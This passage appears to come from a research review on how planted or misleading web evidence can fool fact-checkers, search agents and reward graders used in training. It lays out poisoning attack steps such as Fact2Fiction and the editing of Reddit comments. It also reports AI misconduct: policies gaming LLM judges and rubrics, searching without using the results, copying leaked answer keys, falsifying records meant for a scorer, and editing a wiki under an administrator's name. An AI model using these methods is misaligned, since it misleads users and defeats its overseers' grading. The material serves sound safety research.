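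The attacker can't see inside the fact-checker, but he can submit a claim and read the verdict along with its justification, a written explanation of the reasons. The attack then runs as follows:

1. A language model splits the claim into as many as ten sub-questions, imitating what the fact-checker probably does.
2. It plans a false answer to each sub-question. The answers have to agree with one another and contradict the reasoning in the justification.
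3. It divides the permitted number of planted texts among the sub-questions, with more for those that mattered most in the justification.
4. It guesses which searches the fact-checker will run.
5. A second model writes the texts, of about 30 words each, and the program matches them to those searches.

The researchers added these texts directly to each claim's collection. With one planted text for every 100 genuine ones, a typical claim had about eight planted texts.

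The researchers attacked only claims that the system had already judged correctly, which came to between 265 and 274 claims per system. An attack succeeded if it reversed the verdict, from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round. A broader measure, the system fail rate, also counts verdicts that changed to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". They also recorded what share of the retrieved items were planted.

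The table gives attack success rates with planted items at 1% and 8%. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, adds the claim's wording to false evidence so that a search will find it.

| Planted text | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% | Simple system, 1% | Simple system, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim, or a denial of the true one | 17.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 16.4% | 24.2% | 26.8% |
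| An instruction to give the wrong verdict | 19.3% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| False evidence written by a model | 24.5% | 42.4% | 31.8% | 43.4% | 25.7% | 56.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 57.4% |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 65.7% |

Against DEFAME and InFact, an explicit command worked hardly better than simply repeating the false claim. DEFAME's search did find the commands, which made up 43% of everything it retrieved at the 1% level, but DEFAME still kept most of its verdicts.

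False evidence also worked when it made up a minority of the search results. At a 1% poisoning rate, only a quarter of the items InFact retrieved came from the Fact2Fiction attack, yet the attack reversed 46% of InFact's verdicts. The system fail rate was higher, at 65.3% for InFact and 55.8% for DEFAME.

The choice of model accounts for much of this. When the researchers ran DEFAME on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o mini, the attack's success rate at 1% fell to about 25%, though it was still 46% to 47% at 8%. Against the original DEFAME, the success rate rose to 50.9% at 1% and 70.6% at 8% when the attacker used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, to plan and write the false evidence.

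### What a justification gives away

The researchers tested the attack without each of the two planning steps that depend on the justification. When the attacker spread his texts evenly over the sub-questions, success at 1% fell from 42.4% to 34.6% against DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% against InFact. When he kept the uneven spread but planned his false answers without reading the justification, it fell only to 40.9% and 43.4%. Knowing which parts of the claim had decided the verdict was therefore more useful than knowing exactly what to contradict. The advantage shrank at 8%, where the attacker had enough texts to cover every part.

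A policy in training usually gets only a number from its grader, so it can't use this information directly. An outsider might get it from sample gradings that the developers publish, or by running an open-weight grader. Keeping the explanations secret also has a downside, because other people can use them to find the grader's mistakes.

### What splitting a claim protects

Splitting a claim did help against attacks that treated the claim as a whole. At 8%, PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4% of the simple system's verdicts but only 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's.

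One claim was that Sean Connery had written a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG plants texts about the claim as a whole, such as a report that Connery's friends confirm the letter. But a fact-checker that splits the claim into parts also searches for where the story first appeared. The planted texts don't cover that, so the search returns genuine evidence that the story came from Scoopertino, a satirical site about Apple.

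This protection mostly disappears when the attacker splits the claim too. At 1%, Fact2Fiction succeeded about equally often against the simple system (43.4%), DEFAME (42.4%) and InFact (46.0%). The researchers' guesses at the sub-questions worked even against DEFAME, which has no fixed list of them. Many graders use rubrics that already divide an answer into parts, and if the developer publishes the rubric, an attacker doesn't have to guess the parts.

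### Filters that look for odd text

He, Li and colleagues tried three defences at the 1% level. In the first, the fact-checker received a reworded version of the claim the attacker had prepared for. This reduced the attack's success rate only slightly, to 39.4% for both systems.

Clustering worked better, because texts written for one attack tend to resemble each other more than genuine documents do. A program can sort the retrieved texts into two groups and discard the group whose texts are more alike. This cut Fact2Fiction's success rate to 26.0% against DEFAME and 26.6% against InFact, and PoisonedRAG's to 10.0% and 13.9%. Fact2Fiction probably stayed more effective because its texts address different sub-questions and so vary more. Even with clustering, about 47% of verdicts were wrong in some way, because many that weren't reversed became undecided.

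The third defence measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled strings of characters have high perplexity, but Fact2Fiction's texts were ordinary prose. Their scores overlapped so much with those of genuine evidence that a cut-off would have removed a lot of both.

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, found a similar problem with newer filters. RAGDefender, which reportedly detected 94% of earlier attacks, caught only 27% to 38% of fluent false evidence. Their own filter, GLAD, compares each retrieved sentence with the others in meaning and vocabulary, and it caught 70% to 86%. But GLAD keeps ten sentences out of twenty, so discarding sentences at random would catch about 50%. The setting also differs from a poisoned search, because Qazi and colleagues planted false sentences in the evidence that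 a fact-checker learned from, then tested the fact-checker on clean evidence.

### Do newer models resist?

Well-made false evidence can fool even a capable model. In *The Facade of Truth*, a 2026 study of deceptive evidence, GPT-5 recognised 96.0% of a set of realistic false claims when it had no fabricated evidence. A basic form of fabricated evidence lowered this only to 94.0%, but the rate fell to 63.6% after one round of refining the evidence and to 58.8% after two. Tests that use crude forgeries may therefore make a grader look safer than it is.

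In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) refined false evidence by having two language models debate each claim, one arguing for the true verdict and the other for the false one. The resulting texts outperformed earlier attacks on four fact-checking benchmarks and got past most of the defences. But the attacker inserted these texts directly into the evidence that the fact-checker read, so they didn't have to turn up in a search first.

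The widest comparison of recent models covers search agents that recommend products and services. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting the attacker's choice, and counted how often the agent recommended it. Across all attacks, the rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

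Hidden commands succeeded 0.3% of the time on average. The success rate was 14.2% for a single page that posed as an authority, 24.8% for three pages that seemed to agree independently, and 37.2% for a chain of pages that cited one another. To test whether the content or the hiding place made the difference, the researchers put either a command or a false factual statement in the same invisible parts of a page. Gemini 3 Flash followed the command in 2.3% of cases and accepted the statement in 18.2%.

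In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, one source succeeded 39% of the time, two apparently different sources 55%, and three 77%. Repeating the same source made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the pages in the results. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that more copies of a claim overturned more correct answers. But their copies were paraphrases, which a model could mistake for separate reports, and eight of them could easily fill the three places in each set of search results.

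Other evidence suggests that some of the resistance comes from models' prior knowledge. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, built four artificial webs with thousands of articles about invented events, and removed any question that a strong model could answer without searching. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it had unlimited searches and the true articles were still there. It averaged 6.61 tool calls per question, compared with 6.45 without the false article. People who tried a sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

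A model asked to recommend antivirus software knows the main brands and can ignore an unfamiliar one. Chen, Ren and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.4 mini searched very little and appeared to rely on what it already knew. Prior knowledge helps a grader less, because developers give graders search tools largely to check facts that the model doesn't know.

Suspicion also causes errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the attacker's products, but in eight of ten tests with no attack, it wrongly rejected either the real software agent OpenClaw or a legitimate add-on for it. A grader that did the same would mark down true answers about new things.

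### Short edits to pages that agents already use

Most of these experiments assume that a search returns the attacker's page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how often that happens with agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. The agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 differently worded questions comparing the same kinds of product.

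An attacker can therefore add a comment to a page that already ranks well. The researchers simulated this without changing the real web. They ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o mini. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, their program inserted about 13 words into the page's search-result snippet to promote an invented product or business. In another test, it added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads.

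| Agent | Search returned the edited page | Report named the invented product | Report named it, when the page was returned | The same, with full threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% | 29.7% |

The first three result columns show tests with one edited page per topic, and the last shows tests with three. In the full-thread test, the added text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. OmniThink resisted best, apparently because it passes on only the passages most similar to each part of its report.

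Results also varied by topic. When the edited page appeared, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a medical-supplement forum said people were already trying such attacks. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, which recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

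Some conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers used the agent's earlier searches to pick each page, and an outsider usually can't see those searches. A real comment also might not appear in the snippet, and a moderator might delete it. But the researchers put the added text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without publishing false text, so they measured how often the agents cited user-written pages instead. Such pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's agent may still have read such pages without citing them.

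These results matter for graders like the one in CaRR, which reads both the snippets and the page text behind an answer's citations. A short comment on a popular thread could reach such a grader on many related questions, and the attacker wouldn't have to predict any of them exactly.

### Three defences for research agents

The simplest defence is to block user-written sites. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight of them, the number of pages Co-STORM retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average quality score of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. That loss is tiny, but the researchers still conclude that blocking harms quality. They argue that their scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the value of first-hand experience. This is plausible for restaurant recommendations, but the loss might be negligible for a grader checking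 a product recall. However, a block list wouldn't stop a false page on an ordinary site.

Filtering the input by perplexity failed because the snippets with planted text were slightly more fluent than the genuine ones, so the filter would have removed genuine comments first. A language model could instead inspect every snippet. The researchers calculated that this would require 33% to 61% more model calls, or 7% to 11% more if it covered only user-written pages, but they did not measure how much planted text it would catch.

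Finally, they looked for signs of the attack in the finished reports. A misled report was very similar to the clean report on the same question, more so than clean reports on different questions in the same topic group were to each other. This is partly because the first comparison is between reports on the same question, while the second is between reports on different questions. Still, an attack that adds one sentence barely changes a measure of overall similarity.

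### Attacks that adapt

A defence that stops current attacks may fail once the attacker adapts. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested search agents against an attacker that learns from its failures. A language model compares records of successful and failed attacks, rewrites the attacker's strategies and keeps up to ten of the best. The agent's instructions describe these strategies. In one condition the description is one round out of date, and in the other it is current.

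The researchers tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on 100 questions from each of three sets. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the forged document as evidence or gave up because it couldn't resolve the contradiction. Against an up-to-date defence, the attack succeeded in 65% of cases on average after three rounds, while a fixed attack called AuthChain succeeded in 37.5%.

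Most of that difference comes from agents giving up. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and question set, agents facing the adaptive attack used the forged document 17% of the time and gave up 48% of the time. Under AuthChain, they used it 24% of the time and gave up 14% of the time. Adaptation therefore made the attack much better at preventing an answer, but not at spreading a particular falsehood.

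Warning the agent helped some models far more than others. On one question set, describing the first-round strategies to the agent cut the combined attack success rate from 69% to 16% against GLM-5.1, but only from 71% to 60% against Qwen-Turbo. Filters based on keywords or perplexity made almost no difference.

The attacker in this experiment could read the agent's full reasoning after every attempt, which neither an outsider nor a policy in training can normally do. For a grader, the result would also depend on the reward for an undecided verdict. If that reward is 0, an attacker could suppress true answers by leaving the grader undecided, without getting it to accept a false claim. The contradiction check in *Train for Truth* has the same weakness, because a single conflicting passage can trigger it.

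### True pages that answer a different question

Fact-checking the retrieved pages wouldn't stop every attack, because a page can mislead without containing anything false. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions into similar-looking ones with different answers. They then took pages that correctly answered the rewritten questions and added them to the search results for the original ones. For example, an agent asked to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture found a page about the film that the presenters had first announced by mistake, and gave that film as its answer.

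They tested three models on four benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for search, fell the most, from 69.3% to 52.0% on one benchmark. It gave the answer to the rewritten question 27% of the time. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 mini fell from 65.0% to 52.7% and Gemini 3 Flash from 74.3% to 71.0%.

In 100 sampled runs each of Tongyi and Gemini, the added pages always appeared in the search results. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and Gemini in only two. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with the added pages, in some cases because it used the added answer as a clue.

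The researchers also told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the question's exact conditions and to state what each piece of evidence supported. It then gave the planted answer 14.3% of the time instead of 20.7%. Its accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so it must have replaced many of the planted answers with other errors.

In the kettle example, suppose the manufacturer also sells a larger model, and the agency did cancel that model's recall in May. An accurate page about the larger kettle would get through a filter for false statements, but it could lead a careless grader to pass the false answer. A grader has an advantage over the agents in this experiment because it starts with a specific claim and can check whether the page is about the same kettle. Zhang, Huang and colleagues did not test whether graders do this reliably.

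### From a wrong verdict to a wrong reward

The fact-checking results apply qualitatively to graders, since both systems judge a claim by what a search returns, but the exact percentages are less likely to apply. Fact2Fiction's attacker knew each claim in advance, had read the system's reasons for its verdict, and could place text directly in the collection. An outsider trying to influence a training run usually has none of these advantages.

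A planted page tends to cause the same error every time, as a false Wikipedia passage would in *RLAC*, and consistent errors do more damage than random ones. Suppose half the rollouts give the true answer and half give a false one. If poisoned evidence makes the grader err at random in 42% of gradings, true answers earn the reward 58% of the time and false ones 42%, so training still favours true answers, but more slowly. If the grader instead errs every time on 42% of the questions, the policy learns the false answer to those questions as reliably as it learns the true answer to the rest. He, Li and colleagues report what share of claims flipped but not whether the same claims flip at every attempt.

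False evidence could fool a grader more easily if the same model serves as both policy and grader. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked several models to rate the credibility of their own product recommendations from 0 to 1, without showing them the search results again. When an attack had succeeded, the models rated their recommendations 0.61 on average, while a separate model rated the same recommendations 0.30. When the attack had failed, the two ratings differed by only 0.05.

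A grader that stops reading sources would be safe from poisoned ones but would miss many ordinary mistakes. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a language-model judge the source material behind an output raised the share of errors it caught by 32 percentage points.

A direct test would put planted pages in a grader's search results and measure the rewards. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark that could form part of this test. It keeps each claim and its correct label fixed while varying the share of poisoned evidence, so a developer could find the share at which a particular grader starts to fail. It doesn't test whether the grader's search would find a planted page, or how training on the grader's verdicts would affect a model. None of the experiments on fact-checkers and search agents described here trained a policy on the misled systems' verdicts,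 so they can't show how many poisoned grades it takes to change a model's behavior.

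## Do models in training learn to shape what their grader reads?

None of the studies discussed here documents a policy that learned to plant or select false web pages for a grader that searches, but researchers have observed parts of that behaviour separately. Policies in training have learned to write answers that a judge wrongly passes, and to run searches whose results don't affect their reasoning. Agents whose training was over have gained points from pages that gave away the answers, and their searches have left pages for other agents to find. In one case, agents tried to alter records that they expected a scorer to read.

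### A style of answer that fooled a judge

The clearest example of a policy learning to exploit its judge involved no web pages. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, which combined four small open models with four mixtures of rewards. In 12 runs, some or all of the reward came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. GPT-4o compared each answer with the known correct one, following a long prompt full of worked examples. An answer earned 1 if GPT-4o called it correct and 0 otherwise.

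In one run, which trained the smallest model on HotpotQA alone, the scores stayed flat for about 400 steps and then rose steeply. They also rose on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. Su took 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of the run and searched each one for the known answer or its main words. GPT-4o had passed 31.3% of the answers, up from 5.3% for the untrained model. But only 6.7% contained the known answer or its main words, about the same as the untrained model's 8.0%.

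The training curves show an even bigger jump, to about 95%, and Su doesn't explain why the later sample was so much lower. The false passes recurred when GPT-4o graded the same answers five more times, passing between 32% and 34% of them each time.

The look of the answers had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section labelled "Key context", compared with at most 13% elsewhere. They were also longer and used more bullet points and bold text.

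To test how much the layout mattered, Su had GPT-4o reformat answers without changing their content and then grade them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. The trained policy's answers gained 10 points in one such test and lost a little in three others, which suggests its layout already suited the judge fairly well. A strong model may improve an answer while reformatting it, so these gains may not come from layout alone.

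Even the best reformatting left the untrained model well short of 31.3%. The invented context may account for some of the difference, though Su did not test it separately. In the kettle example, such a section might mention a retest that never happened. An outsider could put the same kind of false evidence on a web page, but here the policy would write it into the answer. A grader that looked up the retest would probably catch the fabrication, unless a web page supported it. Training against a grader that searches could therefore favour false context that a page happens to support.

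Su's result also reveals a weakness in the outcome gate. GPT-4o was given the correct answer and still accepted wrong answers. A known answer protects the reward only if the comparison is reliable, and a language model that makes the comparison is another grader that the policy can exploit.

Su later switched to a five-line prompt that instructs the grader to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem did not return in many further runs, which is encouraging. But the old prompt had failed in only one of the 12 runs that used it for training, so these successes are weaker evidence for the new prompt than they might seem.

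### Rubrics that reward mentioning things

Optimizing against a rubric can go wrong in a similar way when no single correct answer exists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 ICML paper, studies policies trained on medical and scientific questions. During training, one model checked each answer against the rubric. The researchers then compared its verdicts with those of three leading models from different families.

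When the grader used in training was weak, the scores it gave rose a lot, but the other three graders did not confirm the improvement. The false credit grew during training, and much of it came from a few recurring mistakes. The weak grader passed multi-part criteria when an answer met only some of the parts. It also gave credit for points an answer only implied, or for text only loosely on topic.

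A stronger checker made fewer of these mistakes, but it could not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete and included more of what the rubric asked for, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

This matters for rubrics written from search results, such as those in DR Tulu, because a false claim on a web page can become a criterion. The policy in this experiment improved most on criteria that reward mentioning things, so it would probably learn to satisfy a criterion based on a false claim as readily as one based on a true claim.

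### Searches that don't inform the answer

A policy can also learn to search without using what it finds. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They trace it to a common reward for search agents:

R = λ·R_format + (1 − λ)·R_answer

R_format measures whether the agent called its tools in the required form, R_answer measures whether the final answer is correct, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures whether the search results influenced the answer. An agent that already knows the answer, or guesses it, can run a few searches, ignore the results, and still get the full reward.

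Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with access to an additional source of information. Afterwards, 94.6% of its tool calls went to web search and 3.2% to opening the pages it found. It was less accurate than the original agent on five of seven question sets. This pattern alone is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent could have good reasons to prefer one tool.

In a second, more telling test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content" and left the surrounding structure in place. DeepResearcher wrote in its next piece of reasoning that it had found the information, then moved on to the next check. The researchers print one example and report that the pattern held across questions, but they don't give a count.

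This behaviour is a form of misleading context for a grader that reads logs, and it does not require a page with false information. The log contains real queries and real results, and the agent's notes describe the results as useful. A grader that takes this as a sign of careful research may reward work that the agent never did. To notice this, the grader would have to compare the notes with the results.

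Ma and colleagues' proposed remedy requires the agent to label each set of results as helpful or unhelpful and to cite the useful items. During training, a program sometimes replaces the cited text with something unrelated. The agent earns a reward if its confidence that the results are helpful then falls. The agent trained this way answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher.

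Part of the same reward could make planted evidence more effective. If the policy has labelled a set of results unhelpful, the program may replace one of them with text that a language model wrote to look relevant, whether or not it is true. The policy then earns a reward if its confidence rises. This teaches the policy to pay attention to what it reads, but may also teach it to trust any text that seems to answer the question. Ma and colleagues do not report testing the finished agent against deliberately false pages.

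### Pages that give away the answers

Agents can also raise their scores by finding pages other people have posted. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for cases where a search agent came across the questions and answers to the test it was taking. Many of these were on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. Some test makers had restricted access to their files, but other users had uploaded open copies.

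Three agents from the search company Perplexity retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copied dataset and submitted that instead. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

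The problem depended on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. But the researchers recognised copies only by certain words in their Hugging Face addresses, so they would have missed copies elsewhere.

The grader marked the answers in these cases accurately, since they matched the correct ones. But the score was misleading, because the test makers wanted to measure reasoning or knowledge and the agent had found an answer key. An outcome gate would not prevent this in training, because it would reward every copied answer, and the policy could learn to look for answer keys.

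Han and colleagues tested only finished agents, so their results don't show that training creates this habit. But developers do see a similar one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives finding answers on public websites as an example of the simple shortcuts that make up most reward hacks. A policy that learns to search for answer keys has learned to choose pages for their effect on its score. Unlike poisoned context, these pages are true and the grader never reads them.

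Leaked answers don't always change a score much. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached by unintended routes on BrowseComp. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Pages that searches leave behind

Anthropic's investigation of BrowseComp also found that agents left public records of their searches during repeated test runs. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent public page for each search query, with the query in the page's address. Later agents working on the same questions sometimes found these pages, and one correctly concluded that several AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle.

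Even if a page contains no answer, the query can show what an earlier agent suspected or how it had divided up the question. Agents that face the same question tend to run similar searches, which makes the traces easier for later agents to find. Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses did not solve the problem.

An agent whose tools only read pages can therefore still add text to the web. Suppose a policy in training searches a shop's website for news that the kettle recall has ended, and the site creates a page with the search terms in its title. A grader that later searched for the same claim could find that page. The page would contain no report, so a careful grader should ignore it, and a search engine might take days to index it. In a long training run, though, traces from early rollouts could appear in the grader's searches when it grades later ones. Anthropic's finding is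 about agents reading one another's traces, and it is unknown whether such a page would ever change a grade.

Some agents have written on public sites more directly. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. They made some edits under the name of a wiki administrator. Their messages were for other agents, not a grader, but the wiki was on the open web, where anyone's search tool might have found them.

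### Records that agents tried to alter

The most direct attempt to change what a grader would read took place during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the research group Redwood Research, describes agents that had cheated to get answers, expected a scorer to read the records of their work, and tried to make those records look legitimate. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some falsified output. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the falsifications as easily noticed tests, and the investigators found no successful change to the original records. According to OpenAI, its grader never checked how the agents had got their answers, so these attempts did not help them.

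### What is still missing

A direct demonstration would need a policy that learns from its grades, a grader that reads material outside the answer, and higher grades that don't reflect better work. Each case above lacks at least one of these.

| Case | Did the model learn from the grades? | Did the grader read outside material? | Did the score rise without better work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented context, in Su's run | Yes | No | Yes |
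| Rubrics for medical and scientific questions | Yes | No sign of it | Yes |
| Searches for show, in the work of Ma and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly: the answers could be right, but the searches added little |
| Leaked test answers found by Han and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Pages left by agents' searches | No | No | Not shown |
| Altered records at OpenAI | No | No, although the agents expected it | No |

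Training systems that meet the first two conditions already exist, including CaRR and DR Tulu. Their developers reported some reward hacking, such as answers copied from search results, but they did not plant false pages or report checking whether their policies had learned to favour such pages.

Developers could easily overlook such a habit. Su noticed a problem because the score rose suddenly, in only one run, and on questions unrelated to the training. If a policy slowly got better at finding supportive pages, its score would rise only gradually, and the developers would probably take that as success.

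The missing experiment wouldn't be very hard to run. Researchers could train two copies of a small policy on the same questions, one with a clean collection of documents and one with planted pages that favour certain false answers. If the second policy increasingly worded its queries to find those pages, or cited them more often, it would have learned to exploit them. The researchers would also need to test it on new questions and new planted pages after training, to tell a general habit from a few memorised falsehoods.

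### Do models learn what graders want?

A policy can learn to shape what its grader reads without any information about the grader, but a model that works out what its grader rewards could adapt faster. For instance, it might recognise that a new grader checks citations and start choosing convenient sources without many rounds of trial and error.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

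The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the two against each other:

1. They wrote a set of artificial documents describing a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and company leaders who prefer honesty. A second set reversed these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set of documents.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

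They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. In some of their examples, models did recognise the conflict as a test and chose the action they expected an evaluator to approve of.

In one task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to its supervisor or break it and finish some coding work. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

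The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it learned from any documents, so the documents that favoured finishing the task changed little. Most of the effect came from the documents that described a grader who valued honesty. Even so, the result shows that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader. In 14 other coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to become more influential during training, while the influence of other authorities changed comparatively little.

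Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The original model shifted its behaviour toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. If this carries over to search agents, a policy that has learned one way to fool its grader may adopt others more quickly.

These experiments did not involve web sources, and the o3 versions had no safety training, so they don't show how a released model would choose its citations. They do make it more plausible that a model would deliberately choose sources with its grader in mind. OpenAI researchers also found that reasoning about rewards, grading and oversight became more common during some of the reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models. Such reasoning seems rare in ordinary use. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports it in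 about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. Those figures count only cases that reviewers confirmed, and ordinary conversations give a model less reason to consider a grader than training tasks do.

OpenAI's review of the July incident gives some evidence from training. In one of the runs that contributed to the main model involved, the model tried more often to find hidden files or evaluation code as training went on, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may be one reason the model behaved as it did in the later evaluation.

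### Do the newest models cheat less?

Several of the newest models cheat much less than their competitors in independent tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian article on the same results, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

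The low rates are good evidence that training can greatly reduce visible cheating. They are also some evidence that the best models wouldn't tamper with logs or deliberately look for false sources. But models with low rates may still cheat sometimes. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit to it.

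Researchers also disagree about what a low rate means. Apollo Research asks whether models are becoming aligned with their developers' aims or "just getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards". A model of the second kind would behave well wherever it expected a grader to punish cheating, and would score well on Gray Swan's test. It might behave differently toward a grader like CaRR's, which doesn't see the pages the model leaves uncited.

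For poisoned pages, the type of test matters more than this disagreement. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts cases where an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. For example, one agent that was told to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A policy that has learned to prefer pages that happen to raise its grader's scores is less conspicuous. It searches the web and cites what it finds, as its developers intended, so it could get a perfect score on a test for rule-breaking.

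## Which anti-spam defences carry over to graders?

A policy that merely selects convenient pages looks much like one doing honest research, so developers may have more success controlling which pages count as evidence than watching for misconduct. Search companies have worked on that problem since the early 2000s. The evaluations of their defences described below measured spam or search results, not grades, so their implications for graders are mostly inference.

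### Trust that spreads from hand-checked pages

People who write useful pages have little reason to link to spam. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, built a ranking method on this observation. Experts check a small set of pages, called seeds, and a program spreads trust outward from them along links:

t = cMt + (1 − c)d

Here t lists the trust score of every page, and M divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to. The constant c is 0.85, as in PageRank. The list d gives each good seed an equal share and every other page nothing, whereas PageRank gives every page a share. A link farm builds its PageRank score from the shares its pages receive, and TrustRank removes those shares.

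Take the farm from the history of web search, in which k supporting pages link to a target and the target links back to all of them. If no trusted page links to any of them, the target's trust p and each supporting page's trust b satisfy

b = cp/k

p = ckb

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = c²p. Since c² is 0.7225, the only solution is p = 0, regardless of how many pages the farm has.

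Now suppose a spammer gets one link to the target onto a page with a trust score of 0.1 and ten outgoing links. That page passes on 0.85 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.0085, and the farm's return links circulate it:

p = 0.0085 + c²p, so p = 0.0085 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.031.

Trust scores across the whole web add up to at most 1, so a real page would rarely have a score near 0.1. But the farm multiplies the trust that leaks into it by 3.6, whatever the amount. The formula no longer depends on the number of supporting pages, so a spammer gains nothing by building more of them and would do better to get another link from a trusted page.

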